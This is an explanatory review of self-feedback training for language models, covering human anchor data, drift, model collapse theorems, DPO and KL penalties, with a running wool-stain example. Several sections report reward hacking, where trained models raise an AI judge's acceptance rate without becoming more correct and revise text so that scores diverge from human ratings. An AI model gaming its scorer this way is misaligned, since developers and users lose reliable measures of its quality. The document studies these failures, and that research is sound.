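# Human data in AI self-feedback training: how much is needed and whether it limits drift

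## How self-feedback training works and where human data enters it

Self-feedback training is a family of methods for improving a language model with judgements from a language model. The model writes answers to prompts, it or another model scores or criticises them, and developers train it on the results. They usually repeat this for several rounds, which together make up a self-feedback loop. In self-rewarding training, the model being trained judges its own answers. Developers use these methods mostly because they cost less than the older way of teaching a model what people prefer, which is to pay people to compare answers. That is also slow, and it gets harder as the answers become too difficult for raters to check.

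Most such loops still contain some human data. Developers may start the loop with a few thousand human-written examples, have people label the items that the AI handles badly, or add fresh human labels in every round. Human anchor data means any human-written example or human label that developers keep in a loop to hold the model to human judgement. Researchers have not settled how much of it a loop needs or whether it prevents drift, the movement of a model away from human judgement over successive rounds. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the most contested empirical question in its field is whether such loops keep improving or degrade.

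### One round of the loop

Before the loop starts, the model has usually gone through two stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give it prompts with good answers, often human-written, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make similar answers more likely.

Suppose the first prompt in the loop is "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" The model writes four answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Answer A correctly says, in three lines, to blot the stain, rinse it in cool water and use a wool detergent. Answer B has seven numbered steps, six of them sound and one recommending a hot rinse, which shrinks wool. Answer C recommends a dry cleaner. Answer D treats the jumper as cotton and suggests bleach.

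An AI judge now scores the answers. The judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to score or compare answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual form, in which the developer gives the judge instructions, a prompt and two answers, much as one would brief a human labeller. In this example, the judge instead sees one answer at a time and scores it out of five. It scores each answer three times because its scores vary. The averages are 4.0 for A, 4.7 for B, 3.0 for C and 1.7 for D. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with a label for the better one. B is the preferred answer, D is the rejected one, and A and C are not used.

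Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on such pairs. It compares how likely each answer is now with how likely it was under a reference model, a copy saved earlier, and adjusts the weights to make B more likely relative to D. One setting controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. After training on pairs from thousands of prompts, the updated model writes new answers, the judge scores them, and the next round begins. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used essentially this method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, generating four answers per prompt and averaging three scores for each answer.

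Training on the invented pair correctly taught the model to avoid bleach, but it also made a hot rinse more likely, because DPO rewards answer B as a whole. Someone who knows wool would have chosen A. If the same judge scores the next round, nothing inside the loop will reveal the mistake.

Many systems replace the AI judge with a reward model, which developers train on preference pairs to give any answer a numerical score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people label those pairs, and the language model learns by trial and error to raise its score. A KL penalty restrains the language model by penalizing it more as its output probabilities move further from those of a reference model. If a model labels the pairs instead, the labels are AI feedback. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) lists reward hacking and mode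 collapse (a loss of variety) among the documented failures of ordinary RLHF. So a self-feedback loop inherits these problems, and the extra risk comes from replacing people as the source of the labels.

### Where people can enter

People can supply data before, during or after the rounds.

| Point of entry | What people supply | In the wool example |
|---|---|---|
| Seed examples | Good answers for supervised fine-tuning before round one | A textile specialist answers a few hundred laundry questions |
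| Seed rankings for the judge | Rankings of several answers to one prompt, as examples of good judging | Someone ranks answer A above answer B |
| Labels for some objectives or items | Preferences on one goal while a model labels another, or labels on hard items only | People label accuracy and the AI judge labels tone |
| Checks on critiques | Verdicts on whether an AI-written criticism is right | A person confirms that the hot rinse is an error |
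| Human data in later rounds | Labels on the current model's answers, or earlier human examples mixed back in | People compare answers from round three |
| Final test | Labels that never enter training | The specialist grades answers from every round |

Seed data is easy to overlook when developers describe a method as free of human supervision. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extends self-rewarding training by having the model also judge its own judgements, and its abstract describes improvement without human supervision. But the starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already learned to follow instructions, and the researchers first fine-tuned it on judging examples built from ranked human answers. The abstract's description therefore fits only the self-training rounds that followed, which used no human labels.

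Developers also commonly split the labels by objective. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of AI feedback guided by written principles, originally used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. A final test, by contrast, can detect drift but cannot prevent it. A small set of test items that people have labelled carefully is called a gold set, and developers can also use it to correct AI labels during training.

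### New information and constraints

When people compare the model's answers in a later round of training, they add information that the loop did not contain. A KL penalty only preserves what the model already learned from people, by keeping it close to an earlier copy. Restarting every round from the original model works similarly, and so does replay, which mixes earlier human data into later training. If neither pretraining nor the seed examples taught the model that hot water shrinks wool, none of these three methods will supply that fact.

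Constraints can still have a large effect on drift. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism and then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. In their DPO experiments, which added no new human information between rounds, the preferred answers came from the most recent model and the rejected ones from the initial model. The trait often grew, in some runs to an extreme, when the weights carried over from round to round, but it mostly did not grow when every round restarted from the initial model.

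The choice of reference model can also matter. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the win rate of ordinary repeated DPO against answers from GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7 in the second round to 23.4 in the third. With an average of earlier models as the reference, the third-round win rate was 31.6.

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, found evidence on the other side. Lin trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on programming problems, rewarding code that passed an automatic grader. In one long run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. The same rise and fall occurred in shorter runs across several random seeds, and penalizing changes to the weights did not prevent it. Stopping near the peak helped more. After ten successive training runs, the larger model's success rate was 22.2% with early stopping and 11.8% without,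 though the early-stopping figure is based on three seeds.

Lin's reward came from a grader, so a biased AI judge cannot explain the collapse. This complicates the case for human anchor data, because some decline comes from training too hard on a narrow reward, and a better stopping rule may fix that more cheaply than more labels would. Before crediting human data with preventing drift, researchers have to test whether simpler remedies like this would work as well.

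### Three forms of drift

When training drifts, the judge can become less accurate, the output can become less varied, or the model can exploit flaws in the scoring. Any of these can happen without the others, and a single benchmark score may miss all of them.

The natural way to measure judge accuracy is to check the judge's agreement with held-out human rankings after every round. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* does this on 190 prompts with 580 human-ranked answers. For ordinary self-rewarding training with a control on answer length, agreement over four rounds was 63.0%, 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5%. When the judge was also trained, agreement peaked at 66.6% in round two and then fell to 63.0%. The test set is small, so falls of three or four points are suggestive at best. The researchers attribute the falls to the model's answers having moved away from the kind of human answer in the test.

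Between rounds two and four, the ordinary self-rewarding judge's agreement with people fell slightly, while its agreement with GPT-4 rose from 54.9% to 64.4% on pairs the judge had selected itself. On pairs GPT-4 had selected, agreement barely changed. The GPT-4 tests used answers written by a model and the human test used answers written by people, so the results are only loosely comparable. Still, a developer who checked only against GPT-4 on the judge's own pairs would have concluded that the judge was improving.

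The biases of the component that judged judgements are harder to dismiss as noise. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of five, which leaves little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. In the wool example, A, B and C would all end up near five.

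A judge can improve or stay equally accurate during self-feedback training. Yuan and colleagues found that their model's agreement with human rankings rose over successive iterations. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes a judge of images and text whose scores across two benchmarks rose by about 10% on average in the first round and about 3% in each later round. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tested a self-rewarding judge of argument quality against crowdsourced human ratings. The judge shared its weights with the model being trained, so training changed it. But on pairs where it reached a verdict both before and after training, it picked the argument people preferred as often as before, about 82% of the time. It was right 93% of the time where human preference was strong but only 55% of the time, close to chance, where preference was weak. A test set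 of easy pairs would therefore miss much of the drift that matters.

Researchers can measure variety by sampling many answers to the same prompt and comparing their meaning. If the answers in round one suggest cool water, a dry cleaner and a home remedy, but all sixteen answers in round five give the same seven steps, the output has become less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, took 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model family, and converted them into numerical representations of meaning. The effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On story prompts, vocabulary became more varied while the stories became more alike, so counting words would have missed the decline.

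Olmo 3 lost variety in training that was not a self-feedback loop, so a loop may start from a model that has already lost much of its variety. The baseline for drift should be the model at the start of round one. Some loss of variety is harmless, because a model that stops giving wrong answers also gives fewer kinds of answer. Karouzos and colleagues separated this kind of loss from the loss of variety among correct answers, using tasks with checkable answers. On one set of instructions with verifiable formats, 83% of the loss remained when they looked only at correct answers, compared with 38% on a set of coding problems. The largest losses in one of the two main training lines came on questions about truthfulness and contested values. On contested values, a single answer can misrepresent people who disagree.

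In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) found that self-training on problem-solving tasks can narrow the range of a model's answers while its headline scores improve. A common check for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. But in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), three measures of variety moved in opposite directions under two training methods, while pass@8 and pass@32 on a school-mathematics benchmark showed no effect beyond noise.

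Drift that comes from exploiting scoring flaws is usually called reward hacking. The measured score rises, but the quality it is meant to measure does not. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems, with the true answers hidden from both the model and the judge. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, the inflation disappeared, which is good evidence that the judge's reward caused it.

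The size of the problem depends on how often the model is wrong. Let p be the share of answers the judge accepts, a the true accuracy, f the share of wrong answers it accepts and m the share of right answers it rejects. Then

p − a = (1 − a)f − am,

so the gap can never exceed 1 − a. Zhou had deliberately suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep accuracy low. With reasoning allowed, the gap shrank to around 0.1. It would be a mistake to read 0.94 against 0.20 as typical of a capable model on easy questions. The risk sits with questions that the model often gets wrong and whose wrong answers look plausible.

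Even when Zhou required judges from three model families to agree, they accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers. Making the judge commit to its own solution before using the model's answer cut acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%, without human labels. This method suits questions with one checkable answer, but for advice, such as how to remove a stain, the hidden check has to come from people. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) used human ratings as such a check. As a model repeatedly revised its text against a model's scores, those scores diverged from the human ratings, although the scoring model and the human raters had the same instructions.

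### How errors pass from round to round

The concern about inherited errors is older than these loops. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to train a model on tasks too hard for one person to judge. A person splits a question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current model and combines the replies. The model learns to imitate this team's answers, and the improved model then supplies the copies. There is no outside score, so the person conveys the goal only by choosing the subquestions and deciding how to combine the replies. A mistake in a subanswer can therefore end up in the next training target. In a test on a mathematical puzzle, the team's accuracy at each level of difficulty was slightly below the model's own accuracy one level down, because one correct answer required several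 correct subanswers. A second model learned to imitate the person, and the researchers had to keep updating it because the replies it received kept changing. A hand-coded algorithm took the person's place in these experiments, so they provide little evidence about how well people would do the job. A self-rewarding loop is similarly recursive but usually involves no person after the seed data.

Inherited errors may also grow over successive rounds of training. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which political bias intensified over rounds, and reports that self-rewarding training amplifies a judge's preference for its own output. Roe and colleagues found that growth was rare outside DPO. When they trained models on documents written by earlier models, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth was common in their continual DPO setting, which is closer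 to a self-feedback loop. However, their preference labels always favoured the newer model, which is cruder than using an AI judge.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof can establish conditions under which a self-feedback loop improves or stays stable, but its practical value depends on whether real loops meet them. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), for example, defines the reward for an answer as the log-probability that the model already gives it. This reward contains no term for human judgement, so a guarantee about it extends to answer quality only if probable answers are good ones. That assumption can fail, because a model can give a bad answer high probability.

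Controlled experiments are better at identifying causes. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one ingredient and keep the rest of the training the same, as Zhou did with the judge's reward. Removing the human labels can show what they contributed. Most such experiments use small models and a few rounds, so the amount of human data that is enough there may not be enough for a much larger system.

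Developers can use human ratings to measure how far a model has moved from human judgement, provided that the raters are reliable and the test items resemble what the model now writes. To identify the cause, developers also need a comparison run.

Developers' reports describe what companies do with their largest models, which outsiders cannot reproduce. The reports seldom compare a model with one trained the same way but without the human data. Without that comparison, if a developer collects human labels in every round and the model turns out well, readers cannot tell from the report alone whether the labels were needed.

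## Theory: what share of human data keeps a self-training loop stable

No theorem yet gives a percentage of human labels that keeps a self-feedback loop faithful to human judgement. The existing proofs mostly concern a simpler process, in which a generative model (one that produces text, images or other data) is trained to imitate a mixture of real data and its own earlier output. These proofs still show which features of a loop determine whether its errors build up.

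### A toy model

An invented example shows how a small share of human data can limit drift without removing it. Let b be the model's bias, for instance how much it overrates long answers. The data that the model produces carry this bias into the next round and add a further amount d. A share a of the next round's data comes from people, whom the example assumes to be unbiased. If the new model takes on the average bias of its training data, then

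b(next) = (1 − a)(b + d).

The bias stops changing when it reaches (1 − a)d/a. The table sets d = 1 and starts with an unbiased model.

| Human share of data | Bias after 3 rounds | Bias after 20 rounds | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 20.0 | Grows without limit |
| 5% | 2.7 | 12.2 | 19 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 7.9 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |

With 5% human data the bias is bounded, but only at 19 times what a single round adds. After three rounds, about as long as many self-feedback experiments run, this loop is only a tenth less biased than one with no human data. A short experiment could therefore show almost no benefit from a share that would greatly reduce the bias over fifty rounds.

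Human data have biases too. If the people in the example have a bias h, the final level becomes h + (1 − a)d/a, and adding more of the same human data never brings it below h.

### Mixing real data back in

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved a condition under which retraining is stable. In their set-up, each round fine-tunes the current model on all the original real data plus λ times as many samples from the model itself. The model converges to the best version that its architecture allows, provided that it starts close enough to that version and

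λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

Here ε is the distance between the best version's output and the real data. The constant α measures how sharply the fit to the real data worsens as the model moves away from its best version, and L measures how much that curvature can differ between nearby data points. Even if the architecture can match the data perfectly, so that ε = 0, λ has to be below 1/2, which means that real data must make up more than two-thirds of the training set.

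The two-thirds condition is sufficient for stability, but Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether anything like it is necessary. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, a diffusion model stayed stable even with equal amounts of real and generated data. On 70,000 images of faces, the same type of model was stable only with λ below about 0.5, which happens to match the theorem. Every model that trained only on its own output got steadily worse.

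The theorem also assumes unlimited samples. With finite samples, each round adds some new error, and the guarantee is only that the model stays near the best version. Each round's error shrinks by a constant factor in every later round, as in the toy model, and the total error is the sum of what remains.

Some real data seems necessary in general. Bertrand and colleagues show this by repeatedly fitting a bell curve to samples from the previous fit. The curve's spread shrinks towards zero, and larger samples only slow the collapse. However, the real data need not be new. The same original examples can be reused in every round, because the distribution they came from never changes.

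Developers can also keep the old synthetic data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two policies. Under replacement, each model trains only on the output of the one before it. Under accumulation, each new batch of output joins the original data and all the earlier batches. They worked out the second case exactly for linear regression, building on an earlier result for the first. Let E be the error of the first model, which trains on real data. It equals s²k/(m − k − 1), where s² is the variance of the noise, k the number of input variables and m the number of examples per round. After n rounds, the error is

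- nE under replacement
- E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) under accumulation, which never exceeds about 1.65E.

After 20 rounds of accumulation, only 5% of the data are real, yet the error is 1.6E, compared with 20E under replacement. With more rounds, the real share falls towards zero, but the error stays bounded. The stability of a loop therefore depends on what happens to the rest of the data as well as on the share of human data.

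Accumulation works here because the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives. Its noise moves the fitted model by a fraction 1/i, which adds 1/i² to the squared error. This depends on the noise being independent from round to round, so that errors partly cancel. If every synthetic batch instead adds the same bias in the same direction, the contributions are 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. That sum grows slowly but without limit, reaching 2.6 times the per-round bias after 20 rounds and 4.2 times after 100. An AI judge that overrates long answers adds this kind of bias, so accumulation would slow the resulting drift but not stop it.

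Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, each trained from scratch on short children's stories. The models got worse at predicting held-out stories when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed as good or improved when it was added to the earlier data. Adding data also gives later models more to train on, so the researchers ran a control in which the training set grew just as fast but was entirely synthetic. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so the extra data explains only part of the benefit.

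The results for images were less clear-cut. For one type of image model, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the faces it generated lost details such as glasses.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the "real" stories in the language experiment, so it tests whether a loop stays close to its original dataset, not whether it stays close to human writing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list RLHF-style human filtering as future work.

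### When a preference selects the data

In a self-feedback loop, the judge's choices push every round in the same direction. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed such loops. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, summarise the result and extend it. In the model that both groups use, the generator produces several candidates, one of them wins with a probability that rises with its reward r, and the next generator learns to imitate the winners. With many candidates, one round changes the probability p of an output x to

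p(next)(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the model's outputs).

In the wool example, the judge gave answer A 4.0 and answer B, the one with the hot rinse, 4.7. If those scores are the rewards, the odds of B over A roughly double every round, so a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer favours B by about a thousand to one after ten rounds. As measured by the reward, this loop has succeeded. Ferbach and colleagues' title refers to optimising human preferences, which is accurate when the reward reflects what people want. When the reward comes from a flawed judge, the same process makes the model increasingly favour answers that the judge wrongly scores highly.

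Falahati and colleagues say that mixing in real data only partly restores variety. The wool example helps show why. Suppose A and B are equally common in the human data and selection doubles the odds of B each round. With 10% human data, A settles at about 9% of the model's answers, and with 50% it settles at about 36%. The human data keep A from vanishing, but A stays well below its share among people.

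Real data may help even less when the selection is adversarial. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes tests on CIFAR-10 in which an attacker corrupted some of the selections. Adding real images moved the output closer to the real distribution, but a limited amount did not defend against the attack. These tests are closer to a worst case than to a typical loop, because an ordinary AI judge is not designed to do damage.

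Falahati and colleagues ask whether variety can survive without any real data in the loop, and they show that it can if the selection reflects conflicting preferences. In their set-up, one reward governs a fraction q of the selections and a second reward governs the rest. Their proof makes several assumptions:

- Each reward has its own region of near-best outputs, the two regions do not overlap, and the starting model sometimes produces outputs in both.
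- Selection never favours outputs outside these regions.
- Outputs that are near-best on one reward do clearly worse on the other.

The probability of everything outside the two regions then shrinks to zero. The first region's long-run share of the output lies between (q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂), where q is the share of selections made with the first reward, and κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much each reward also favours the other's region. If both κ values are 0.1 and each reward is used for half of the selections, the first region ends up with 44% to 56% of the output. If the first reward is used for 5% of selections, q is smaller than κ₁ and the lower bound no longer guarantees the first region any share, so a small minority's preferred outputs could vanish.

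Experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. When one reward governed 10% to 30% of selections, the variety of image classes was almost as low as with a single reward, and it recovered only as the split approached even. In another test, which used learned models of image quality as rewards, the outputs kept their variation on a reward mainly when that reward was used in selection, so including some preferences does little to protect those that developers leave out.

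Falahati and colleagues also describe the limit as a fair compromise. When the two regions are far enough apart, the final mixture is the weighted Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, each raised to the power of its weight. But the size of each side's gain cancels out in the proof, so the best split is always q to 1 − q, regardless of how strongly people feel. The result is therefore less informative about fairness than it may seem, because whoever sets q chooses the compromise.

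They ran two tests on language models. The first trained a small GPT-2-style model for 20 rounds on texts selected for two different target lengths. The further apart the targets were, the more varied the lengths stayed. The pool of texts started with 1,000 human-written passages and grew each round, so retained human text may have contributed to the result.

The second test is closer to preference training. In each of 30 rounds, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, generated 500 continuations and was trained on the selected ones. One fixed model scored helpfulness and another scored safety. Selecting for either quality alone damaged the other, while an even mixture kept both competitive. The mixture also kept the wording more varied, with about 60% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47% to 49% under a single reward. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly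 a model predicts held-out text, rose by about 6 with the mixture and by 8 to 9 with a single reward.

The mixture slowed the decline in this test but did not stop it. The comparison had no run with human data mixed in and no human ratings, so it cannot show whether two rewards can substitute for human data. The loop also still involved human judgement, since in this theory the rewards represent what people want. The theory assumes that the rewards do so correctly and never change.

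### The guarantee for self-rewarding training

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* gives a guarantee for self-rewarding training with the model's own log-probability as the reward. An exact update raises every answer's probability to some power greater than one, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each round squares them before rescaling. The first answer rises to 66% after one round and 98% after three.

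The main theorem concerns how often the final model remains unsure of its own favourite answer, meaning the one to which it gives the highest probability. Suppose the loop runs for T rounds with n samples in each. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the favourite has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

(1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

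Three quantities in this bound describe the models:

- c is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite answer on any prompt in any round.
- γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up.
- κ₀ describes the starting model: it is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the favourite. If the favourite always has a probability of 1%, κ₀ is 100.

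The theorem also assumes that the class of models under study contains the ideal result of the update.

The starting model's κ₀ appears only in the second term, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The researchers conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model, whereas a single round can fail badly. They also prove a matching lower bound for the single-round case. On some hard problems, no self-rewarding method can push the failure rate below a level proportional to √(κ₀/n) in one round.

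The conclusion about the starting model is weaker than it sounds. The definition of c covers every round, including the starting model, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, and removing it at most halves the bound. A starting model that assigns low probability to its most likely outputs makes c small and the first term large, and further rounds do not reduce that term.

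κ₀ measures only how confident the starting model is, not which answer it ranks highest. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so under exact updates the most probable answer at the start remains the most probable in every round. If that answer wrongly recommends a hot rinse for wool, the loop converges on it. Human seed data help determine the initial order, and nothing in the theory makes that influence fade.

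The guarantee therefore does not establish that the model agrees with people. The researchers note that the early rounds do not aim at an external true preference. Such training can still be worthwhile. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many different mistakes, concentrating on its most common answer raises its success rate to nearly 100%. But if the most common answer is right on only 70% of prompts, a loop that works perfectly produces a model that is 70% accurate and almost certain of every answer.

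It is also unclear how much the theorem covers self-rewarding systems like the one Yuan and colleagues built, where the model grades answers in response to a written prompt. The model can give an answer it was unlikely to produce a higher grade than a more likely one. Grading can therefore correct the model's initial ranking of answers, but it can also introduce new errors.

### What carries over to preference training

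The finding that applies most broadly is that random and systematic errors need different remedies. Larger samples and accumulated data easily reduce random error, but they do little about a judge that makes the same mistake every time. New human labels matter for these systematic errors.

The percentages carry over much less well to preference training. In generative retraining, a real example is a sample of the output the model should produce, so two-thirds real data has a clear meaning. In preference training, a human label marks only which of two answers is better. A hundred labels on pairs the judge gets wrong could affect its errors far more than a thousand on easy pairs.

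Old human data may also lose value faster. Bertrand and colleagues could reuse the same images because they were always correct examples of the target. A label comparing two early answers is still true in later rounds, but the model may no longer write anything like either answer. Only experiments can show whether reusing old data helps in practice.

Training in practice also differs from the theories of Ferbach and colleagues and of Falahati and colleagues, which assume that the model imitates selected outputs exactly. DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers as well, and developers usually add a restraint that these theories omit, such as a KL penalty.

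The largest gap is that the judge may change. Both theories of selection keep the rewards fixed. In self-rewarding training the judge changes with the model, so a biased model can become a more biased judge. The toy model can represent this with a factor g by which each round multiplies the existing bias:

b(next) = (1 − a)(gb + d).

If g is 1, this is the original toy model, and any human share above zero keeps the bias bounded. If g is greater than 1, the human share must exceed 1 − 1/g to do the same. For example, if each round increases the existing bias by a fifth, g is 1.2 and the threshold is about 17%. With 10% human data the bias grows without limit, with 20% it settles at 20 times d, and with 50% it settles at 1.25 times d.

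This is only an illustration, but it shows why a share of human data that is safe with a fixed judge could be far too small with one that trains along with the model. None of these papers estimates g for a real judge. Researchers could do so by running a loop without human data in training and checking the judge against human labels after every round. If the bias grows by similar amounts each round, a small share of human data would be enough to cap it. If the growth speeds up, that would suggest that the loop needs a minimum share.

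## Reference-model penalties: the mathematics and the tests

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference model without new human labels, so it is an alternative to human anchor data. How much it limits drift during self-feedback training depends on the penalty's strength and on whether developers keep the same reference model throughout or replace it every round.

### The objective and its optimum

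For each prompt, training looks for the model π that maximises

(average reward of π's answers) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that π gives. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. As Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) set out in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, this problem has an exact solution:

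π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. So each answer starts from its reference probability, and training multiplies that by a factor that depends on the reward. If two answers have equal rewards, their relative odds stay as they were in the reference model.

Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers share a flaw, such as padding, and the judge wrongly gives those answers one extra point. The odds of a flawed answer start at 1 to 9, and training with β = 1 multiplies them by e (about 2.72), which raises the share of flawed answers from 10% to 23%.

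### Fixed and moving references

If the developer keeps the original reference model and the judge does not change, the target stays at 0.23 in every later round. If the developer instead resets the reference to the latest model each round, the odds grow by another factor of e each time.

| Rounds | Fixed reference | Reference reset each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
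| 2 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.94 |

Substituting the solution into itself gives the general rule. After k rounds with resets and an unchanged reward, the model's probabilities are proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(k·r(y)/β) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/(β/k)),

where π₀ is the original model. This is what a fixed reference would give with β divided by k. Five rounds at β = 1 therefore permit as much movement as one round at β = 0.2. The penalty fails to prevent this because it only ever measures the latest step. Over three rounds in the example, the KL divergences of the separate steps add up to 0.31, while the divergence of the final model from the original is 1.00.

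With β = 1, the moving-reference rule is the same formula that Ferbach and colleagues derived for selection without any penalty. A penalty whose reference moves every round therefore does not change the long-run result.

Resetting the reference model is nonetheless the usual practice in self-rewarding training. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard loop as using each model as the reference for the next. A fixed reference limits good changes as well as bad ones, so resetting it allows an improving model to keep improving.

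The fixed reference's advantage also depends on the judge staying the same. With a fixed reference, the target depends on the judge's current scores, not its earlier ones, so mistakes the judge has stopped making no longer affect it. But if the judge trains along with the model and its unearned bonus grows from one point to three, the target rises to 0.69, the level that three resets would have produced.

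### Where the penalty sits in DPO

The derivation of DPO, which Alami and colleagues credit to Rafailov and colleagues (2023), rearranges the solution above to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

r(y) = β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z.

It then assumes that the judge prefers answer w to answer l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The Z terms cancel in the subtraction, which leaves the loss for one pair:

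−ln σ( β · ln[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β · ln[π(l)/π_ref(l)] ).

A developer can therefore adjust the restraint by changing β or the model whose probabilities go in the denominators. In the wool example, suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer B and halved that of the rejected answer D. The weight that DPO gives this pair has then fallen from 0.50 to 0.20 with β = 1, but only to 0.47 with β = 0.1, so training with the smaller β keeps pushing the two answers apart for much longer.

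The fixed-reference target of 0.23 assumes that the labels are as uncertain as the scores imply, so that an answer with a one-point lead wins about 73% of comparisons. If the developer of a loop with an AI judge instead always labels the higher-scoring answer as better, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers widens, whatever the value of β. The penalty then slows the model's movement without setting a firm limit, so how far the model moves also depends on how long it trains.

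### Over-optimisation curves

Measurements of what happens as a model moves away from its reference come mainly from ordinary preference training rather than from loops. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained models against one reward model, the proxy, and scored the results with another, the gold model, which stood in for human judgement. As training continued, the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

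R = d(a − b · ln d), with d = √KL,

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The formula implies that the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is back at its starting level when d is e times as large. In terms of KL divergence, a model that goes about 7.4 times as far as the peak has lost everything it gained.

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy's score at any given distance from the starting model but did not measurably improve the gold score. In that experiment, the penalty worked much like early stopping, affecting only how far the model moved from its starting point. This fits Lin's later finding that stopping near the peak helped more than penalising changes to the weights.

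DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not stop win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse. Small models and those with a tight limit on KL divergence also relied more on simple features such as length. A strong penalty may therefore make a model change less overall, but with a larger share of that change going towards the kind of flaw that AI judges often reward.

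The peak's position should depend on how much human data the proxy has learned from. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) frames this as the problem of how much KL divergence a developer should allow given M pairwise comparisons. In a self-feedback loop, M is hard to interpret because the judge can produce any number of comparisons without bringing the reward closer to what people want.

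### Penalties when feedback is unreliable

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) contains the most direct test of β under poor feedback. In one setting, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote flawed solutions to school mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model first learned from these solutions, then went through four rounds of DPO on comparisons from the smaller model. The researchers varied β from 0.01 to 10 and replaced half or all of the comparisons with correct ones.

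When all comparisons were correct, smaller values of β worked better, because the model had to change a lot to unlearn the errors in its first training set. When the comparisons were unreliable, a small β made the model worse, and only a narrow range of larger values produced any gain. But a β large enough to prevent the damage also blocked most of the useful change. In the main comparison, accuracy with unreliable feedback fell from 35.9% after the first round of DPO to 34.1% after the fourth.

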